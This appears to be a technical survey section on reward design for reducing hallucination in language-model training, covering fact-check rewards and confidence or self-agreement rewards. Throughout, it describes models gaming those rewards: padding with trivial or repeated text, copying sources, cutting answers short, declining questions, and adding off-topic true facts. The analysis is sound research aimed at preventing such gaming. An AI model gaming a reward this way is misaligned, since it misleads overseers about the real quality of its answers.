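GRPO cannot update the policy until every sampled answer has a score. Chen and colleagues at Meta trained on about 4,000 questions with four answers each, or about 16,000 answers. The original VeriScore takes two minutes per answer, so checking them one after another would take 22 days. Their rebuilt version takes less than five seconds per answer, which cuts the total to 22 hours. It extracts claims from all the sentences at once instead of one by one, runs the Google searches in parallel, and sends the claims in batches to eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B.

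*Baichuan-M3* saves time by storing verdicts and reusing them for identical or similar claims. This works because answers to the same medical question vary in wording but repeat many claims. As the store grew, the share of claims it could settle rose from under 40% to about 80%, and external searches fell by roughly 85%. Matching by similarity causes some errors, since two claims that differ only in a drug's dose may be treated as the same. *Baichuan-M3* also replaces GPT-5 as the claim extractor with an 8-billion-parameter model, which finds 73% of the claims that GPT-5 finds. The policy receives no penalty during training for false claims that the smaller model misses.

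### Meta's three-part reward

Chen and colleagues wanted to correct the increase in hallucination caused by training models to reason. They found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than comparable models without reasoning training.

When the reward is the share of claims that are supported, a single safe claim scores as well as fifty true ones and is much easier to write. Adding a reward for the number of true claims creates a different problem, because the policy can then recite facts that have little to do with the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise by VeriScore's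 standards but nearly useless.

The final reward has three terms:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·ln(1 + F) + μ·W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer from the untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0 otherwise. The judge is also the untrained model. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The table applies the formula to four invented answers, with μ = 0.1 and a judge assumed to prefer the two long on-topic answers to the reference and reject the other two.

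| Answer | F/(T + 1) | Reward, λ = 0 | Reward, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim, true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Fifty claims, all true, on topic | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Fifty claims, forty true, on topic | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Fifty claims, all true, off topic | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The one-claim answer scores badly even without the detail term, because the extra 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero halves its precision. The reward protects less well against irrelevance. Winning the comparison adds only 0.1, the equivalent of ten points of precision, so the off-topic answer scores lower than a flawless on-topic answer but higher than one with ten errors. With λ = 0, an on-topic answer needs 45 true claims out of fifty to match it.

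Chen and colleagues compared several settings on six sets of questions. In the next table, precision is the share of claims that were supported, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
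| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The paper's main results come from the run that rewarded precision and relevance with the detail term switched off. The hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. Answers still became more detailed, with the number of supported claims per answer rising by 23%.

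Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers in this experiment, although Chen and colleagues warn that it can. The extra 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. Answers did get shorter earlier in the project, when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the most precise of ten sampled answers and the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. In live training, irrelevance was the bigger problem. The win rate fell to 43.5% with precision alone and to 36.9% with the detail term added, even though the latter improved both precision and detail. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but irrelevant.

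Live checking was only slightly more accurate than checking in advance. DPO on stored pairs, chosen for their difference in precision, reached 67.8% precision, compared with 68.1% for the main model. However, the DPO model's win rate was only 37.8%, partly because its training lacked the relevance term. Live training on precision alone, which also lacked that term, had a win rate of 43.5%.

The evaluation used the original VeriScore, which extracted and judged claims with different language models from those in the training checker, so the gains do not come only from fitting that checker. But nobody checked the answers by hand. Precision was below average on biographies, where it rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, still leaving more than half of the claims without support.

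### One point for an answer without contradictions

Meta's reward gives partial credit for a partly true answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) removes partial credit. Its Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The training prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, the existing reply to each prompt was used as a Google search query, and up to ten web pages were stored per prompt. During training, a keyword-based retriever picks the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with them in one pass, without extracting individual claims first. On the hardware used, this method checked two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

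A search for contradictions lets an invented detail pass if none of the stored pages covers the subject. That may happen often, since search results rarely contradicted even the unsupported claims that Song and colleagues examined. The benefit is that obscure truths also pass, and the policy does not lose its reward because of a poor search.

The table gives hallucination rates for Qwen3-8B, measured as the share of claims in long answers that are false or unsupported and the share of short questions answered wrongly. The last column gives the score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to general requests. Higher AlpacaEval scores are better.

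| Training | Biographies | All long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore as reward | 51.7% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 45.8% | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, which the paper gives as its long-form result, is for biographies only. On the other set of long answers, the two rewards were nearly equal, at 29.2% for Binary RAR and 29.5% for VeriScore. Binary RAR had a clearer lead with the smaller Qwen3-4B, averaging 37.7% against VeriScore's 46.9%. For Qwen3-8B, the two rewards differed more in their effect on general helpfulness. The model's AlpacaEval score fell by 1.4% in relative terms with Binary RAR and by 22.8% with VeriScore.

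The biographies became shorter mostly because they contained fewer false claims. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, "I don't know" contradicts nothing and earns the same reward as a correct answer. On PopQA, where most questions are about obscure entities, the untrained model gave roughly 20 right answers and 71 wrong ones per 100 questions. After training, it gave 18 right and 27 wrong, and declined 55. Its Accuracy-Engagement Distance, where lower is better, fell from 0.76 to 0.61; declining every question would score 0.71. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told the trained model to guess anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, against 20.2% before training, so it had not lost the knowledge. Since this reward never penalises declining, only the KL penalty keeps the policy answering.

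Two features of the comparison may favour Binary RAR. First, the VeriScore reward appears to have measured precision without relevance, and Meta's experiment had already shown that this lowers the win rate. *Only Say What You Know*, which uses both rewards as baselines, adds detail and relevance to the VeriScore version. Second, Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any of ten general benchmarks, including AlpacaEval. The VeriScore run lost more than 20%, so the rule either did not apply to it or took effect too late.

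### Does all-or-nothing scoring resist gaming?

Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a binary reward helps because a policy can't get partial credit for changes of style that happen to raise the checker's score. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, a binary reward multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor. Any two passing answers therefore keep their relative odds, so training doesn't favour a bland passing answer over a rich one. A graded score shifts the odds between any two answers whose scores differ, even if the difference is only noise in the checker.

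However, short answers pass more often. Suppose each claim independently has a 10% chance of contradicting the documents, and the reference model writes five-claim and fifty-claim answers equally often. Then 59% of the short answers pass and only 0.5% of the long ones do, so 99% of passing answers are short. Training moves probability from failing answers to passing ones, and nearly all of it goes to the short ones. This happens even if the checker makes no mistakes. Under the precision term in Meta's reward, the short answers would average 0.75 and the long ones 0.88.

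The other drawback is that an answer with one error in fifty claims gets the same reward as an answer with fifty errors, so correcting nine mistakes out of ten earns nothing extra if one remains. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 96% chance that all eight fifty-claim answers in a group will fail. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also saw this shortcut in practice when they tested different KL coefficients. At 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both its hallucination rate and its AlpacaEval score. At 0.003, its answers stayed informative. Their main runs used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the smaller one, so the safe value probably varies between models.

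They also tried three other ways of scoring. Giving a reward of 1 whenever at least half of the claims had support still made the model less helpful, which suggests that using only two reward values is not enough to prevent this. Rewarding the share of claims without contradictions led to true but less relevant statements, and using a 0-to-10 rating from the same verifier pushed the policy towards styles the verifier scored highly. Binary RAR did better than all three, but all the tests were on one family of models.

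In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter all-or-nothing reward that required positive support for every sentence. To score coverage, they had language models list the points a good answer to each question should include. With Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the coverage score fell from 0.46 to 0.33. With a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, full support rose from 21% to 51%, while coverage fell from 0.36 to 0.16 and the number of factual sentences per answer fell from 19.4 to 8.6. Coverage fell even though they gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge, which they had added because answers in early runs shrank within a few training steps.

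Wang and colleagues then added detail and relevance terms like Meta's to the all-or-nothing check. The number of factual sentences recovered on Qwen3-4B but stayed at 8.9 on the second model. Rewarding the listed points directly, with weights of 0.5 for full support, 0.4 for coverage and 0.1 for relevance, raised coverage above the untrained level on both models, but only 27% and 38% of answers were fully supported. On biographies written without source documents, almost no answer was fully supported under any of the rewards, as one would expect when a single error makes a long answer fail.

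In finance, a graded penalty did better than an all-or-nothing one. Yin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, trained models to describe financial data from retrieved documents. They split each answer into facts with four parts (entity, metric, value and date) and rewarded it with

r = exp(−η·min(n, γ))

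where n is the number of wrong facts, η sets how fast the reward falls, and γ caps the number of errors that count. With η = 0.5, for instance, one error lowers the reward from 1 to 0.61 and a second lowers it to 0.37, so correcting either one pays. Qwen3-8B scored consistently higher for faithfulness with this reward than with a binary one, and training settled faster.

A second term rewards an answer that contains at least as many facts as the model's answer before training. On a public test set, answers averaged 13.4 facts before training, 13.5 after training with this term, and 12.0 after training without it. The term counts wrong facts as well as right ones, so Yin and colleagues rely on the error term to keep the model from making up facts to reach the required number.

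These experiments used different tasks and definitions of error, so they do not show which kind of score gives the most accurate answers. They do suggest that all-or-nothing scoring is not enough to stop models from gaming the reward. Binary RAR also needed a well-chosen KL coefficient, and the stricter check in the experiments by Wang and colleagues needed a separate reward for content.

### Dilution and copying

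A model can also lower its error rate by adding trivial true claims instead of removing false ones. If two of its ten claims are false, adding ten trivial truths cuts the rate from 20% to 10%. *Baichuan-M3* identifies this dilution as one of two ways models exploit a standard hallucination penalty. The other is excessive caution, such as cutting answers short.

To prevent dilution, the developers group claims with similar meanings, so that a paraphrase of a true claim adds nothing. They then weight each group and penalise the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain:

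R_fact = −(sum of the weights of failed claims) / (sum of all weights)

A claim's weight is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. This is meant to penalise errors in central statements more than errors in marginal ones. But a trivial truth that has its own sentence matches that sentence almost perfectly, so it gets a high weight too. Adding ten different trivial truths could therefore still dilute the penalty, although repeating one truth in ten versions could not.

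To prevent excessive caution, the penalty depends on the answer's task reward, which is a score from 0 to 1 for meeting a list of medical criteria:

R = R_task + λ(R_task)·R_fact, with λ(R_task) = σ(50·(R_task − 0.85))

The logistic function σ makes λ 0.08 at a task reward of 0.80 and 0.92 at 0.90. If a fifth of the weighted claims fail, an answer with a task reward of 0.80 gets a total of 0.785, while one with 0.90 gets 0.715. This creates an odd incentive near a task reward of 0.85, where a slightly worse medical answer gets a higher total whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims fail.

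Fact-aware training lowered the share of refuted claims from Baichuan-M3, a model with 235 billion parameters, to 2.45%, compared with 4.68% for the same model trained without it. The share of uncertain claims was 2.07%, compared with 3.64%. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell only slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, training on the task reward alone raised the hallucination rate to about 8%. A fixed penalty prevented that rise but made the medical answers much worse. The adjustable penalty brought the rate down to about 3.5% with little loss in quality.

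The developers also compared the model's claims with what it appeared to believe when they probed it separately. After fact-aware training, the share of refuted claims that matched the model's beliefs rose to 44.9%. They conclude that training mostly taught the model to keep to what it knows, not new facts. This fits a limit of any fact-check reward, which can make a model less likely to state a false belief without teaching it the true one. The developers also conclude that the remaining errors are mainly "honest" ones, but this goes too far, since more than half of the refuted claims still did not fully match the model's beliefs.

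KnowRL checks the reasoning that precedes the answer against a knowledge base. Comparing only the final answer with a gold answer would miss a policy that reached the right birthplace by inventing a baptism record. KnowRL reports fewer hallucinations on three test sets and no loss of reasoning ability on two others, and an independent reproduction has since retested both KnowRL and Meta's method. The factual reward is the share of facts that are supported, so the policy can raise it here too by diluting false facts with trivial truths. If three facts out of six are false, adding six trivial truths raises the share from 0.50 to 0.75. This padding would also be harder to notice, because it leaves the final answer unchanged.

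Copying is an even easier shortcut when the policy can read the documents itself. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) gave models retrieved passages with each question and rewarded the share of sentences that the passages supported. A copied sentence almost always has support. In one dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those the models wrote themselves.

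Training Qwen3.5-9B on this reward raised the supported share from 87% to 99%, but the share of words copied from the passages rose from 39% to 73%, the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and fewer answers contained the expected facts. Adding a KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals rose from 6% to 15% and the model wrote more empty sentences, such as answering a question about a song by saying that it "was released". A direct penalty on copying reduced it to 12%, but the model then declined 65% of the questions. Pham and colleagues got better results by scoring each sentence separately and giving no credit to copied or empty ones.

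### What the largest laboratories disclose

It is hard to tell from public sources whether the largest laboratories use fact checks as rewards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview reports separate hallucination tests for factual errors, factual errors in other languages and questions with false premises. These tests measure the finished model and do not show which rewards were used to train it.

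OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on the related risk that models reason about how an evaluator will grade or reward them. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford criticise the card for giving "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, and for omitting even the number of test items.

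## Rewarding low entropy and self-agreement alone

Since April 2025, researchers have published several methods that reward a language model only for its confidence or consistency, without the documents a fact check needs or the gold answer a correctness reward needs. If the question asks for a scientist's birthplace and the model answers Lyon, the reward depends on how confidently or consistently it gives that answer, whether or not Lyon is correct.

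### RENT, TTRL and EMPO

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT, which works on single tokens. It takes the entropy H_t of the next-token distribution at each of the T steps of an answer, averages it and reverses the sign:

r(y) = −(1/T) · Σ_t H_t

Two answers to the same question contain different tokens and so earn different rewards. These differences remain when GRPO compares answers within the group, whereas a penalty on the whole question would be the same for every answer and cancel out.

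Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *TTRL* (2025), rewards a model's answers for matching its own majority vote. The model answers a question 64 times, the most common final answer becomes a provisional label, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions, without their correct answers.

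EMPO, from Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, groups the sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and pays each answer its group's share of the samples:

r(y) = (number of samples that mean the same as y) / (number of samples)

Suppose a model is asked ten times where a scientist was born, and it answers Lyon six times, Grenoble three times and Dijon once. TTRL rewards each Lyon answer with 1 and every other answer with 0, which gives GRPO advantages of +0.82 and −1.22. EMPO gives rewards of 0.6 for Lyon, 0.3 for Grenoble and 0.1 for Dijon, and the advantages are +0.78, −0.89 and −2.0. If the scientist was born in Grenoble, both methods make the right answer less likely.

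Zhang and colleagues foresaw that a model could raise this reward by settling on frequent wrong answers. To guard against this, EMPO skips questions with very high semantic entropy, where the answers are unreliable, and those with very low entropy, where further training risks overconfidence. Such a filter keeps moderate cases like the birthplace question, which has an entropy of 0.90 nats out of a possible 2.30.

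### The case for confidence as a reward

The case for rewarding a model's confidence or self-agreement starts with labels, which are expensive and become scarcer as problems get harder. Prabhudesai and colleagues compare the model to a student in an exam, who gets no feedback and has to rely on confidence, though they acknowledge that confidence does not guarantee a correct answer. They found that confidence in the last few tokens of a response tracked accuracy best. Zhang and colleagues add that a well-trained base model already has the reasoning skills it needs. On this view, training only has to make the model choose its good lines of reasoning more often, and in a good model, consistent answers are more likely to be correct.

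The table gives some of the reported gains, as percentages of correct answers. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong school students. GPQA is the larger set of science questions from which GPQA-Diamond is taken, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test across many subjects.

| Reward and model | Test | Untrained | Trained | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RENT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 27.0 | 15.6 with a reward for format only |
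| RENT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA | 31.1 | 36.5 | 33.8 with a reward for format only |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | |
| TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 29.1 | 27.7 | |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics tests | 30.7 | 48.1 | 46.8 with gold answers |
| EMPO, Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 32.1 | 50.1 | 54.5 with gold answers |

Results in mathematics are strong. EMPO did slightly better than GRPO with gold answers, and TTRL tripled its model's AIME score. Part of such gains comes from formatting rather than reasoning, because an untrained model often loses points by not putting its answer where the grader looks for it. Prabhudesai and colleagues therefore also trained models on a reward for format alone, which produced about a quarter of RENT's gain on AIME. On MMLU-Pro, five worked examples in the prompt lifted the untrained model from 32.1% to 46.8%, only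 about three points below the model trained with EMPO. Zhang and colleagues also found that the untrained model matched and sometimes overtook the trained one when both had tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. They conclude that EMPO makes a model better at selecting abilities it already has and does not create new ones.

TTRL's results are harder to explain as selection. A model that only learned to always give its majority answer could not beat its original majority vote. Yet two TTRL models scored 48.9% and 68.1% with single answers, while majority votes over 1,024 samples from the untrained models scored 37.3% and 50.8%. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on TTRL, report these figures in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They label the test as AIME 2024, but the trained scores are the ones that TTRL's own paper gives for AMC, an easier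 competition, so the comparison may mix two tests.

### Why scattered errors help

On AIME 2024, the majority label was right for only 37% of the problems at the start of TTRL's training, but 92% of the individual rewards were right. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A weak model's wrong answers scatter, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples. Nearly all the wrong answers therefore differ from the wrong label and correctly receive a reward of 0.

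Reward accuracy overstates how well the method works, though. Suppose that 17 of 100 samples give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right one and 78 are scattered errors. The method rewards the 17 and gives the rest zero. The zeros for the 78 scattered errors are correct, so reward accuracy is 78%, but training raises the probability of the wrong answer the 17 samples share. *TRUER* (2026) examined the rewards in a TTRL run on MATH-500. Late in training, rewarded wrong answers made up 82% of the reward errors, while overall reward accuracy still looked high.

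Factual errors may scatter less. A false birthplace is often a big city or a place where the person worked, so many samples will give the same wrong answer. If six of ten samples give Lyon, three give Grenoble and one gives Dijon, and the truth is Grenoble, then rewarding the majority answer rewards Lyon and denies Grenoble. Only the Dijon sample gets the reward it should, so reward accuracy is 10%.

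### Evidence from questions that need knowledge

GPQA is the closest to a factual test in most of these papers, although its questions mix recall with reasoning. TTRL's six main models gained 24.4 points on average on MATH-500 but only 2.4 on GPQA-Diamond. RENT's six models gained 8.4 points on average on GPQA, but rewarding format alone produced a gain of 5.6. Prabhudesai and colleagues also tried rewards decided by coin flips, which raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 31.1% to 34.2% on GPQA, negligibly less than the 34.6% it reached with majority voting.

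EMPO's gains on MMLU-Pro varied by subject. With the 7-billion-parameter model, training scored 6.7 points higher than the five-example prompt in science and mathematics, the same in the social sciences and 1.7 points lower in the humanities. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 9.5 points higher than the prompt in science and mathematics and 5.8 points higher in the humanities. This suggests that the reward helps most where a model can work the answer out.

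An independent comparison by Wang, Wang and colleagues, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), is less favourable. They ran RENT and TTRL on five models and six benchmarks, and scored the final checkpoint of a fixed training budget because a user without gold answers can't tell when a model has started to get worse. RENT collapsed before the end in 11 of the 30 runs and TTRL in 3. On GPQA-Diamond, RENT never beat the untrained model. One run collapsed, and another fell from 29.6% to 7.8%. TTRL changed the score by −0.8 to +2.6 points.

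Two other studies use agreement on factual questions, but neither uses it as the only reward. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked each step of a model's reasoning against its other attempts at the question, and gave more credit to steps that the other attempts supported. These step scores depend on gold answers, because support from a correct attempt counts for more than support from a wrong one. The training data included HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On HaluEval, a hallucination test, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 48.0% untrained, 51.1% after ordinary GRPO and 52.4% with the step scores. A rival method that rewarded each step for factuality reached 54.3%.

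Hu and colleagues had a good reason to expect agreement to help. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated answers they examined, the reasoning error concerned a fact that the model got right when asked about it separately. Such errors tend to vary between attempts, so comparing the attempts can expose them. The 70% figure comes from a dataset the paper otherwise uses for mathematics training, so the share may differ for questions about people or places.

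The second study, *Do I Really Know?* (2026), tested a simpler use of agreement on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Models that declined to answer whenever their samples disagreed gave fewer hallucinated answers, but they also declined some questions they would have got right, especially the smaller models. Disagreement therefore carries information about facts, and rewarding agreement removes that information. Before training, a model whose samples are split between Lyon and Grenoble can detect the split and decline to answer. Training on this reward makes it name one city every time, so its samples no longer show that it was unsure.

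None of these experiments trained a model to answer factual questions from memory with agreement as the sole reward, so the effects described here are partly inferred. A model that names the right city six times in ten would probably learn to name it every time, which is an improvement. A model that is guessing would learn to repeat its most common guess. The formulas also treat "I don't know" like any other answer, so a model that declines in six samples of ten would learn to decline every time, and one that declines in three would learn to stop declining.

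### The sharpening result

He and colleagues show where majority voting leads when training repeats it on one question. Their derivation uses the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with the current policy as the reference in each round. The majority answer has a reward of 1, so its probability is multiplied by e^(1/β). Every other answer has a reward of 0 and is multiplied by 1. Dividing by the new total gives the majority answer's next share, p′, from its current share, p:

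p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The result is simpler in terms of odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is correct, so its share approaches 100% from any starting point. The other answers split the remainder in the same proportions as before.

Suppose β = 1, each round of training reaches its optimum, and a wrong answer has a probability of 40% while the right one has 35%. The last column of the table gives the semantic entropy in nats, treating the remaining 25% as a single answer.

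| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Others | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 35% | 25% | 1.08 |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% | 0.57 |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 0.30 |

By the measure that EMPO sets out to minimise, the model has improved in every round. Its accuracy has gone from 35% to 4%.

In real training, each round takes one small step that covers only part of this distance. The theorem therefore assumes that every update raises the leading answer's share and that the same answer stays in the lead. He and colleagues checked both assumptions on four mathematics problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 samples per step. The leading answers started with 7% to 15% of the samples, stayed in the lead throughout, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result for majority voting,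 where the most likely answer's probability converges to 1 whether or not that answer is true.

Other rewards for confidence have the same tendency. Under EMPO, for example, an answer's multiplier is e^(p/β), where p is that answer's share, so the more common of two answers always gains on the less common one. He et al. give a looser argument for the token-based rewards, some of which favour likely answers directly while others favour peaked distributions.

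A KL penalty could in principle stop the process. In the table, the reference moves with the policy. If it stayed at the original model, the wrong answer would stop rising at 64%. But when He and colleagues added a KL penalty with β = 0.005, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. They attribute this to the reward and the penalty working against each other. The formula suggests a simpler reason. At this β, the multiplier is e^(1/0.005) = e^200, which takes the leading answer to practically 100% even with a fixed reference.

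Counting more votes does not help either. Wang and colleagues split the error of a majority label into sampling error, which shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows, and the chance that the model's most likely answer is wrong, which stays the same. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the wrong one wins the majority vote about 73% of the time with nine samples and about 95% with 65.

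### What happened on 17,000 problems

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with rewards based on majority voting and once with rewards based on gold answers. At first, majority voting matched or beat gold answers on three competition tests. As training went on, samples agreed with the majority more and more often, but the rewards became less accurate and test scores fell.

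They then varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples per question for majority voting and four rewards based on token probabilities. Performance eventually fell in nearly every setting. Majority voting collapsed sooner with more samples per question, within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted through a full pass over the data. A run that combined the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

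Using the average log-probability of the tokens as the reward, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. In 22 cases, training made the model surer of its preferred answer without changing whether that answer was correct. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. For the two that became right, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even though the model's preferred answer was wrong at first.

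The theorem does not fully explain the collapse. If the leading answer to each question stayed in the lead, accuracy would level off at that of the original majority vote instead of dropping to almost nothing. In the large run, the model also saw each problem only about four times in 1,000 steps. Much of the damage must therefore come from the way training on some questions changes the answers to others. This effect can also be helpful. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems, one at a time, with rewards that mostly favoured wrong answers, it began to solve two problems it had never trained on. TTRL beating its original majority vote is further evidence of this. In mathematics, the benefit may arise because problems share methods. Two scientists' birthplaces have very little in common, so there is less reason to expect training on one fact to improve answers about another.

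### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

The five rewards failed in three different ways, and the formulas account for most of the difference.

One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, so each additional token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a hundred-token answer gets 0.00003. The model learned to write very short answers. He and colleagues suggest that correcting for length would probably reduce this bias.

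RENT's reward and the average log-probability are both averages over tokens, which removes the incentive to be brief and creates an incentive to pad. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5 nats. If the model adds 400 tokens of repeated text, each with an entropy of 0.01 because repetition is easy to predict, the average falls to 0.11. RENT's reward therefore rises from −0.50 to −0.11, although the answer is no better. Under both of these rewards, the model filled its output with repetition. A model can dilute a fact-check penalty in a similar way by adding trivial truths, but here the padding doesn't have to be true.

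Majority voting looks only at the final answer, so neither brevity nor repetition raises the reward. The model can raise it only by agreeing with itself more often, and the decline was slower. The decline was also slow with self-certainty, which rewards next-token distributions for being far from uniform, although its formula also averages over tokens and so might have encouraged padding. He and colleagues think self-certainty sharpens the distribution less aggressively than the other token-based rewards.

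### Where these rewards are safe

In runs of 600 steps, majority voting stayed stable with 32 or 128 training problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When He and colleagues repeated the three smallest sizes with different random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was about half as large for the policy trained on 32 problems as for the one trained on 512. Their explanation is that a model can memorise a few dozen answers without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

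Test-time training often fits within this limit because benchmarks are often small. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 improved the model on those problems and on AIME 2024 without collapse.

"Stable" has a narrow meaning in these experiments. In one, He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the model's majority answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of the samples. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but scores on the competition tests had gone up. The training succeeded at improving the model's mathematics in general but failed completely at reducing false answers to those 32 questions.

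With some rewards, training can collapse even on a small dataset. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, seven of RENT's eleven collapses happened on competition sets of at most 83 problems. The stable small runs in He and colleagues' study used majority voting, which does not reward padding.

Results also depend on the model. Trained on the same 17,000 problems, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a version of the Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. The larger Qwen3-4B became unstable sooner than Qwen3-1.7B. These rewards work best where the model's most likely answer is usually already right, so problem difficulty matters too. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, TTRL gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest.

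He et al. propose measuring this in advance by counting the training steps until reward accuracy falls below 1%. Models that took longer to reach that point also gained more from later training with gold answers. Computing the measure requires gold answers, although they present it as label-free, because reward accuracy, as they define it, compares each reward with the one a gold answer would give.

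Several methods try to make the vote more trustworthy. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, give more weight to samples in which the gap between the two most likely tokens stays steady, a pattern they found more often in correct answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when the consensus behind it is strong, which avoids some noisy labels but still rewards any error the model makes consistently. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), concludes that such safeguards reduce the bias, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

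*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) verifies answers with an outside tool, so that a popular false answer can lose the vote. He and colleagues tried a related idea on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check, so they had the model judge its own. Reward accuracy dropped at first as training pushed the policy towards exploiting the judge, then recovered, and the model eventually performed much better than one rewarded for confidence. But a model that hasn't learned where a scientist was born can't work it out by checking its own answer, and has to look it up.

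## Penalising disagreement among reward models

Entropy and self-agreement measure how unsure the policy is, but a developer can also measure how unsure the reward model is. Many qualities of an answer, such as helpfulness, can't be checked against a gold answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) scores them with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The reward model has gaps in its knowledge, and during training the policy tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. One possible defence is to score each answer with an ensemble of several reward models and lower the reward where their scores differ. This penalty varies between answers to the same question, so it doesn't cancel out as question-level entropy does.

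### Why a reward model overrates invented expertise

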